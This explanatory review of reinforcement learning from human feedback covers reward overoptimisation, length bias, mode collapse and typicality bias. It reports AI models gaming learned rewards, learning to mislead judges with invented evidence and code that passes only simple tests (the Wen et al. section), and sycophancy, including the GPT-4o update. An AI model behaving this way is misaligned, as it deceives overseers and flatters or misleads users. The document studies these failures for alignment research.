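In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), the program picks one of the n outputs at random, with weights that rise exponentially with their scores, instead of always returning the highest-scoring one. As n grows, the distribution of the chosen output approaches the RLHF optimum, and the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

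The drawback of best-of-n and similar methods is that they generate n outputs for every request instead of one. Researchers often use best-of-n to test a reward model, since the result doesn't depend on how well an algorithm like PPO worked. Rafailov and colleagues used it this way for dialogue, where performance levelled off at about 128 outputs and DPO did about as well with a single output.

### The summarisation study of 2020

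*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gave the first strong evidence that this kind of training could improve written text. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on 123,169 Reddit posts and the short summaries their posters had written. They then collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, trained reward models on these comparisons, and used PPO with a KL penalty to optimize the fine-tuned models for the learned reward.

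In an earlier project, labellers approved of summaries that the researchers thought were poor. This time the researchers trained the labellers, gave them regular feedback and sent them comparisons in large batches. The labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other.

Labellers preferred the smaller RLHF model's summaries to the original authors' summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. In one example, a young man asks for advice before a trip to the beach. The imitation model's summary mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago. The RLHF model's summary adds that it is his first date and that they are going by bicycle, though it leaves out how they met. Across the dataset, RLHF improved coverage of the posts' main points most, and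 also improved accuracy and coherence.

The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which can include more, and length explained about a third of the difference between the two kinds of training at 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the post authors' own summaries about 65% of the time. That model was not fine-tuned on news articles, but it summarised them nearly as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

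The study doesn't show whether comparisons are a better use of people's time than examples. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling, and the researchers could not afford an equally large set of carefully written summaries for the imitation model. The summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts were a cheaper but less consistent source. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model with PPO also took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running 320 specialised processors for a day.

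### InstructGPT

Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent to its models. About 46% of the requests asked the model to generate text, such as a story, and another 11% asked for ideas. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, and ran PPO on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels.

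Labellers preferred outputs from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Some of this improvement came from the demonstrations, but the comparisons also contributed a good deal. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model of the same size that had only supervised fine-tuning.

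Results on other measures were mixed. On tasks that required using only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When instructed to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. It still accepted false premises and sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

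RLHF also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by adding a third term to the objective, γ times the log-likelihood of text from GPT-3's original training data, so that prediction training continued alongside RLHF. The term had little effect on labellers' preferences, and the best-known version of InstructGPT includes it.

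### Images

Training image models on human preferences required a large set of choices. In 2023, Kirstain and colleagues released Pick-a-Pic, a dataset from a web application in which users wrote their own prompts and picked the better of two images. A new image then replaced the rejected one, and the user could choose again. The first release contained more than 500,000 choices. A reward model trained on them, PickScore, predicted users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68% for human experts.

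Later that year, Wallace and colleagues published Diffusion-DPO, which trains an image generator on such choices directly. DPO needs the probability of a whole output, which is hard to calculate for a diffusion model, so Diffusion-DPO uses the error in predicting noise instead. The method adds noise to both images in a pair and measures how well the model in training and the reference model predict it. The loss falls when the model in training improves on the reference model more for the chosen image than for the rejected one. The researchers fine-tuned the generator SDXL on 851,000 pairs from a larger version of Pick-a-Pic. Human judges preferred the fine-tuned model's images to those of the original SDXL, even when a second model refined the original's images.

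More recent methods return to reinforcement learning. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO generate a group of pictures for one prompt and compare their scores, as GRPO does with text. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* that such methods get high scores but also learn the reward model's biases. For example, the reward model HPS-v2.1 overrates smooth, glossy pictures. It represents the picture and the prompt as vectors (lists of numbers) and scores how closely their directions match. When the researchers added "realistic" to the prompt, the score of a glossy picture fell, bringing it closer to people's judgement.

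Their method, D²-Align, makes this kind of correction without a hand-picked word.

1. The researchers keep the image generator fixed and learn a single direction in the space of prompt representations. Shifting the prompt along this direction changes the reward model's scores for the generator's pictures.
2. They then fix the direction and train the generator to earn a high score from the corrected reward.

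In the second step, the optimiser can trace the score back through the picture to the generator's parameters, because pixel values can change by tiny amounts. The reward model needs a clean picture, but a diffusion model works on noisy ones. The researchers therefore add a known amount of noise to a clean picture, have the generator predict that noise, and subtract the prediction to recover a picture that the reward model can score.

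Chen and colleagues report that D²-Align reached a higher score in fewer steps than Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, which needed more than 250 steps to reach a similar level. They also report that human evaluations favoured its pictures. The correction changes how the reward model applies what it has learned from people, but it uses no new human choices, so it can't add a preference that was missing from the original data.

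### Music

There is less evidence for music. In 2024, researchers at Google published MusicRL, which they described as the first music generator fine-tuned on human feedback. They started with MusicLM, which generates music as a sequence of tokens, so they could apply reinforcement learning much as with text. They trained one version with two rewards, one for how well the music matched the user's description and one for sound quality. They trained another with a reward model based on 300,000 choices that MusicLM users made between pairs of clips.

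Listeners preferred both versions to the original MusicLM, and they liked a third version that combined both kinds of training best. The researchers also found that sound quality and a match with the description explained only part of listeners' preferences. This supports using direct comparisons, but it doesn't show what else the reward model had learned from them.

### Human preferences in current training

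For tasks with checkable answers, a program can replace the reward model. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a training recipe that begins with mathematics, uses a variant of GRPO, and correctness is the only reward in its mathematics stage. It keeps only questions with at least one right and one wrong sampled answer, because on the others every answer would have an advantage of zero. Both this recipe and *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to use tools for mathematics, omit the KL penalty so that the model can explore more freely.

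The penalty matters less with such rewards because a correct check stays correct however far the model moves from its starting point, while a learned reward becomes less reliable. Nicolicioiu and colleagues add that models often stay close to that point even without an explicit penalty, because training is usually short.

Developers' reports from 2025 describe combining learned rewards with rewards based on checking answers. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with a final stage of 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, and added general requests and preference-based rewards only in the last 400. It reported that longer training on those rewards could lead the model to exploit them. The preferences behind its reward for helpfulness came from another DeepSeek model, not from people. Alibaba used three kinds of reward to train Qwen3 on general tasks. Fixed rules checked features such as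 format, a language model compared some answers with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored tasks that had no reference answer.

Developers' documents from 2026 describe a similar mixture of human choices, rubrics and existing reward models. Human choices now have the clearest role in requests for things like a story or personal advice, where no program can check the answer. Even for these requests, developers increasingly use an AI judge, which may have learned from earlier human choices.

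## When a higher reward stops meaning a better output

A learned reward is a stand-in for quality, and early in training the two usually rise together. Overoptimisation means raising the reward past the point where it still tracks the quality that developers wanted it to measure. The reward can then keep rising while the outputs stop improving or get worse. This can happen for three reasons.

- The reward model is wrong about the judges, and gives a high score to an output that they would reject.
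- The judges are wrong about the output, and approve an answer because they missed an error in it.
- The judges are right about how good an answer seems now but wrong about its later effects, as when someone enjoys reassurance and then acts on it.

Collecting more comparisons can correct a reward model that misrepresents its judges, but not the judges' own mistakes.

### Measuring overoptimisation

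Researchers need to measure quality at many points during training to see where it stops rising, and asking people to judge it each time would cost too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model as the judge instead.

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true quality. They called this the gold reward model.
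2. They had it choose the better output in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of these choices. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a language model for a proxy's score, using either best-of-n selection or PPO, and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the model it started from, and set the starting model's gold score to zero. The gold scores then fit these curves:

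best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how quickly the improvement wears off. Each method has its own values, which also depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β).

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. By the usual formula, that corresponds to picking the best of about 148 outputs. Picking the best of 22,000 gives a divergence of 9 nats, so d is 3. The winning output then has a higher proxy score but is worse, with a gold score of only 0.75.

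Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 outputs, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

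Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and the two follow bell curves of equal width. Outputs that score 2 points above the mean are then, on average, 1 point above the mean in true quality. The score overstates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better output on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs that differ from anything in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping.

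Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's choices to measure quality. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposed a law that links quality to both the KL divergence and the amount of preference data. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Like Gao's experiments, these tests define quality by a model's scores, so they measure only the reward model's errors and not those of human judges.

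### The reward for length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, investigated one specific error, a bias towards longer answers. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: answers to general questions with human judgements, technical answers ranked by website votes, and conversations with computer-generated preferences. On the general questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

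To isolate the effect of length, the researchers sorted outputs into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each band before and after training. The shift to longer answers accounted for 98% of the reward gain on general questions, about 73% on conversations, and 47% on technical answers, which were already close to the length limit.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to outputs of a chosen length. On general questions, simulated judges built from OpenAI's models preferred the results to the original model's outputs 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward. These judges may favour length, so the result doesn't show that people would have agreed. Picking the longest of eight outputs scored only 48%, even though those outputs were longer than the ones from the length-only reward. PPO with that reward must therefore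 have changed something besides length.

Removing length bias without losing useful information is hard. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the general-question data so that longer answers did not win more often, the correlation between reward and length almost disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. A form of data augmentation worked better, reducing the correlation from 0.72 to 0.35 and slightly raising accuracy. Length corrections for direct methods have been less successful. In the 2024 study of DPO and similar methods, a length penalty changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence but did not stop overoptimisation.

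### Fresh comparisons, ensembles and KL penalties

Developers can collect new comparisons as training proceeds, so that the reward model learns from the kind of outputs the language model now produces. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

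k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Fresh data therefore adds βd ln k, or about 1.39βd for four rounds. This gain comes from a calculation, not an experiment. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because it implies that ever shorter rounds would raise quality without limit.

Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models that developers train separately. Their scores tend to differ on unfamiliar outputs, so developers can use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement. In 2023 Coste and colleagues found that this almost eliminated overoptimisation with best-of-n in a version of Gao's experiment. The same year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. If every reward model in the group has learned the same error, they all give a high score and the disagreement penalty has no effect.

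In Gao's experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early, because the gold score at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without the penalty. The researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. A stronger penalty limits the benefit from a good reward as well as the damage from a bad one. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, the average answer to general questions fell from 230 tokens to 120, but the simulated judges preferred the new answers to the ordinary PPO answers only 45% of the time.

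### Wrong answers that convince people

Judges sometimes miss errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to notice. One model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another wrote short programs.

For the questions, the researchers used PPO with two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), and the other on people's assessments of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

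The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes and could run the program. Both groups earned more for correct decisions and did not know which version of the model had produced each output. The last two columns of the table cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

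| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, people approved more outputs, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. Arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and their invented evidence became more believable. In one case, made-up statistics about the economics of publishing persuaded a reader. Faulty programs became harder to read and more likely to pass simple tests. One passed all the tests a student wrote but 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program from the model before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the student's first test.

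Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training program had cut the stories off after about 480 tokens, although the full stories averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the language model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could assess only whether an argument sounded right.

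Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model being trained, switched the latter to the newer Llama 3.1, and let it write out its reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. To separate the effects of these changes, they also ran a version that kept the newer model and the written reasoning but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the story accounted for most of the gain. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, though they found that the programming task also had shortened prompts.

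In a reply printed with the critique's LessWrong version, Wen and colleagues say that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That situation exists, but the readers in their study had the story, and a developer who wanted accurate answers would normally give it to the reward model too. The human results still show that training can make wrong answers more persuasive when the reward can't detect the truth, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

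One response to this problem is to give judges more help. In 2024 Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions from the same collection of stories. Two language models argued for opposite answers and could quote the story, and a program checked their quotations. Human judges who could not read the story reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without the debate. Other aids include dividing a task into smaller parts, writing more tests, and having a second model criticise the answer. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had rarely tested these aids on errors that are both subtle and misleading.

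### Sycophancy

If judges reward answers that agree with them, training can encourage sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it, and more negative feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants also often went along with a user who named the wrong author of a famous poem, even when they could identify the right one.

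To test whether human choices encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, then used the labels to predict which answer people had chosen. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, although no feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

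In a further test, the researchers compared replies that agreed with a user's stated misconception to replies that corrected it. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. The agreeing reply usually lost to a correction with an explanation, but it won 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the best-scoring of 4,096. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so their mistakes show difficulty in recognising the truth more than a wish for flattery.

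Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. Some forms of sycophancy increased during that training, but picking the best of up to 32 outputs with the same reward model reduced others. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of sycophancy in 13 openly available versions of models from five families. Abandoning an answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every version with later training. That later training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so this comparison alone doesn't show that preferences are the cause.

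A model is sometimes right to change its answer after an objection. SycEval, a 2025 test on mathematics and medicine, counted changes under pressure as sycophancy and found them in 58% of cases, but about three-quarters of those changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues also object that researchers measure sycophancy without asking how people perceive it. An answer that a researcher labels flattery might seem merely polite to the user.

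A better reward can make the results of best-of-n selection less sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues showed this by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the reward model scored. They also instructed a language model to be sycophantic and selected the best of its 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the replies chosen by the ordinary reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always chose a truthful reply if there was one.

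### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change to the reward can also make a widely used model more sycophantic. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

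OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that its changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the use of memory and newer data, may have combined to cause the problem. The clicks therefore probably contributed, but the case doesn't show how much.

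The update had passed OpenAI's checks. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some expert testers felt the model seemed slightly "off", but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. The new version did well in A/B tests, which give different users different versions, and OpenAI released it. The company later said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A click can show that a user liked being told to follow an impulse, but not what happened after they followed it.

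OpenAI restored an earlier version and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training and to the model's standing instructions. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. But the clicks are also informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

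### Effects on users

Experiments have since tested whether people prefer answers that leave them worse off. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated these answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

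This is strong evidence for the third cause of overoptimisation, because a reward model trained on those ratings would favour the answers with the worse effect. The experiments measured what people intended to do shortly afterwards, so they don't show whether the relationships suffered. In a 2024 experiment by María Victoria Carro, however, participants trusted a sycophantic assistant less, even when they could check its answers. People may notice more easily when an assistant gives way on facts than when it takes their side in an argument.

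News reports since mid-2025 have described people whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots. These cases can't establish how common this is or whether the people would have become ill anyway. A 2026 mathematical model by researchers at MIT and the University of Washington shows that a sufficiently sycophantic chatbot could cause a false belief to grow even in a perfectly rational user. The model does not estimate how often this happens.

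More time or a second opinion may not help a judge who wrongly predicts what a chatbot's advice will lead to. Liang and colleagues (2025) instead showed judges a simulation of what happened after the advice, such as whether a product met the buyer's needs, before collecting their feedback. Models trained on this feedback helped people reach their goals more often than models trained with ordinary RLHF. The method needs an accurate simulation, which is easier to produce for advice about a purchase than for advice about a quarrel or a novel.

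### Fiction that wins a quick reading

A phrase in a story can also impress at first and disappoint later. The blogger nostalgebraist described this in "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", an essay about fiction by DeepSeek's model R1. Scott Alexander's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (2026) discusses the essay. Nostalgebraist uses the poet Allen Ginsberg's term "eyeball kick" for a flashy phrase that catches the reader's attention immediately. In one AI-written story, for example, someone's laughter has "pooled on the floorboards like liquid amber".

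Alexander and the critics he cites list several such habits. The models join an abstract noun to a physical one, and return to a small stock of images such as echoes, whispers and heartbeats. Some of the phrases mean very little on a second look, so a quick reader misjudges them. Others are good once but become tiresome when they appear every few sentences. A judge who compares two short passages can't detect the repetition, because it only emerges over a whole story or several.

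Alexander suggests that a model with limited ability, under strong pressure to perform well, learns superficial tricks that work on untrained readers. He thinks the models "likely" went through RLHF with such readers as judges, but this is conjecture, and DeepSeek's own account of R1 fits it poorly. Preference-based rewards came in only late in training, and the preferences for helpfulness came from another model rather than from people. R1 may still have picked up human preferences through that model, but nobody has traced this in R1's fiction.

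These habits could also come from the training text. Alexander quotes a Kenyan writer whose school examinations rewarded proverbs, impressive vocabulary and elaborate sentences, and who recognises his own style in ChatGPT's. If enough of the training text was written for audiences with similar tastes, a model could learn the habits from prediction alone. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that general readers liked a prompted model's prose much more than experts did, which is compatible with both explanations. To test Alexander's own explanation, researchers could collect the same readers' choices after a quick and a slow reading, train copies of one base model on each set, and count the eyeball kicks in what each copy writes.

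### Can better methods solve these problems?

Critics disagree about how much of this developers can fix while still training on human preferences. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) call a problem with RLHF tractable if developers could plausibly solve it with better methods while still using RLHF, and fundamental if solving it would require something other than RLHF.

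Their tractable problems include simple mistakes that judges make through lack of time or care, and reward models that generalise wrongly from correct labels. Better pay, clearer instructions, fresh comparisons and ensembles all address these problems. Their fundamental problems include the difficulty of judging work beyond the judges' own ability, outputs that mislead people, and the exploitation of flaws that comes from optimising any imperfect reward.

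The division is useful, but the boundary depends on what counts as RLHF. Khan's judges could answer questions about a story they had not read because two models argued over it for them. If developers trained a reward model on such judgements, some people would call that improved RLHF and others a different method. A fundamental flaw may also be small in practice. Gao's curves imply that every imperfect proxy eventually fails, but that a better one allows more improvement before it does.

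Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a more basic objection in August 2024. He imagined training AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, on people's choices between board positions. The reward model would learn which positions look good to people, a "vibe check" in his words, rather than which positions lead to a win. With enough training, the program would find positions that score highly but make no sense. For the same reason, he argued, developers can't run RLHF on a language model for very long.

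One reply is to use a real test of success wherever there is one, and since 2024 developers have done this extensively for mathematics and code. Karpathy's examples of harder cases were summarising an article and telling a joke. For summaries, approval is only a proxy for accuracy, because a summary can please everyone and still misreport the article. But a joke that makes its audience laugh has largely succeeded, and there is no further fact to check, like who won a game of Go. For jokes, the objection applies mainly to the reward model, which may predict laughter badly, and to judges whose taste differs from the audience's. Karpathy still considered RLHF worth using, because people can pick the best of several poems more easily than they can write one.

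## Why training on preferences makes outputs more alike

A reward model scores one output at a time, and the judges whose preferences it learns from usually compare two. Neither the score nor the comparison measures how varied a model's outputs are over many requests, so training can improve each output while making all of them more alike.

Suppose judges see a hundred pairs of pictures, each with a detailed picture and a plain one, and pick the detailed picture in 70 pairs. A reward model trained on these choices learns to score detail highly, and the image generator then learns to fill nearly every picture with detail. But the judges only chose between two pictures at a time, and they picked the plain one in 30 pairs, so their choices don't show that they want every picture to be detailed. To find out whether people want a generator that always adds detail, developers would have to show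 them large sets of pictures from different generators, which takes far more time per judgement.

How much the lost variety matters depends on the use. Someone who asks for the capital of Italy wants the same answer every time, and a parent who asks for one bedtime story may never learn that other parents got a similar one. But variety matters a great deal to someone who wants twenty different ideas, or to a researcher who uses a model to simulate a population's answers.

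### The collision ratio

Mode collapse means that a model's outputs to one prompt resemble each other more than those of the population it should represent. (A mode is a peak in a probability distribution.) Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure it with the collision probability, which is the chance that two outputs drawn independently for the same prompt are identical. For a distribution p over possible outputs a, this is

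C(p) = Σₐ p(a)²

The collision ratio then compares the model with the target population:

R = C(model) / C(target)

A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the population. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates over-dispersion, where the outputs vary more than the population does. Suppose people divide equally between four answers to a survey question, while a model gives one answer 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. The collision probability is 0.25 for people and 0.52 for the model, so the ratio R is 2.08. Dividing 1 by the collision probability gives the effective number of choices, which is 4 for people and 1.9 for the model.

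Two stories almost never match word for word, so for long outputs the researchers replace exact matches with a similarity score between 0 and 1, averaged over pairs of outputs. The result depends on which kind of similarity the score measures.

The ratio also doesn't measure which answers are common. If 70% of people answer yes and 30% answer no, a model with the two percentages reversed has a perfect ratio of 1.

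### Fine-tuning can err in either direction

Skobelev and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model with too little variety or too much. Let b(a) be the average error in the model's probability for output a, over many repetitions of the training with fresh data. The expected ratio is

E[R] = 1 + [ variance + Σ b(a)² + 2 Σ p(a) b(a) ] / C(p)

where the variance measures how much the model's probabilities change from one repetition to the next. The first two terms in the brackets can only raise the ratio. The third can raise or lower it.

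Small samples can reduce variety. Suppose a model copies the proportions in two tosses of a fair coin. Half the time, both tosses land the same way, and the model will always produce that side. The average collision probability across many such models is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the coin, so R is 1.5, although the models as a group favour neither side. A model's starting point can cause over-dispersion. If 90% of people choose one of two answers, and a model that has barely begun to learn gives each a probability of 0.5, R is 0.61.

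To test this on human data, the researchers took four small models from Google and Alibaba that had already been trained to follow instructions and fine-tuned them on people's answers to three opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked one survey question. Before the fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, all four stayed within 10% of 1 on every survey. Smaller amounts of data sometimes moved the ratio further from 1. The fourth model's ratio on the American General Social Survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it came back down. The models' probabilities for individual answers also moved closer to people's, so the improvement went beyond the amount of variety.

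On programming problems, Google's two models initially produced less varied solutions than human programmers did, while Alibaba's two produced more varied ones. Fine-tuning on working programs written by human programmers moved all four models closer to the human level of variety.

The theory behind these results is a bound on the difference in collision probability:

|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

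If the divergence between the model and the population is 0.01 nats, their collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. Prediction training reduces this divergence, so with enough data from the target population, the model's variety must eventually come close to the population's. But the bound is useless once the divergence exceeds 1 nat, which happens easily with long texts, so the evidence is much better for multiple-choice answers than for stories.

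All of this concerns training on what people answered or wrote. Preference training moves the model toward a different distribution, which may be less varied than people's own writing. If so, more data would bring the model closer to that less varied distribution.

### Typicality bias

Judges themselves may favour less varied text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that preference data contain a typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar, predictable outputs over others of equal quality. They base this on psychological research, which has found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to regard text that is easy to process as truer and better. They write the reward as

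r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the true quality of output y as a response to prompt x. The probability that a base model assigns to the output, π_ref(y|x), is a proxy for its typicality, and α is the weight that judges put on typicality. The last term, ε(x), is noise that is the same for every output to a given prompt.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability per token was also rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Meta's Llama 3.1 as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. Both estimates have a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. An increase of one standard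 deviation in the difference in typicality multiplied an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the base model.

A positive α changes the optimum of RLHF, in which each output's reference probability is multiplied by exp(r/β).

1. Dividing the reward by β and taking the exponential gives three factors: exp(r_true/β), exp((α/β) ln π_ref) and exp(ε/β).
2. The second factor equals π_ref raised to the power α/β.
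3. The third factor is the same for every output to the prompt, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.
4. Multiplying what remains by π_ref gives

   π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ exp( r_true(x, y)/β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α is positive, then γ is greater than 1. Outputs that were already common then gain probability at the expense of rare ones of the same quality.

| Joke | Reference probability | Squared | After training |
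|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Joke A was six times as likely as joke C before training and is 36 times as likely afterwards. The collision probability rises from 0.46 to 0.65, which gives an R of 1.42 relative to the reference model. Among equally good outputs, training has the same effect as sampling whole outputs at a temperature of 0.5. A better reward model would not prevent this, because the bias comes from the judges.

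### How good is the evidence for typicality bias?

Answers matched on correctness can still differ in other merits. Two answers may contain the same accurate facts while one is clear and the other rambles. A base model will often assign the clear answer a higher probability, and raters are right to call it more helpful. Some of the estimated α could therefore reflect a preference for clarity, relevance or completeness. HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence, complexity and verbosity, so researchers could match pairs on those too. A still better test would give judges the same content in two wordings, one conventional and one unusual, that independent readers found equally clear.

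The researchers also checked four preference datasets with five other base models. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. This agrees with the hypothesis, but the test did not control for quality. In one dataset, GPT-4 rather than people made the choices.

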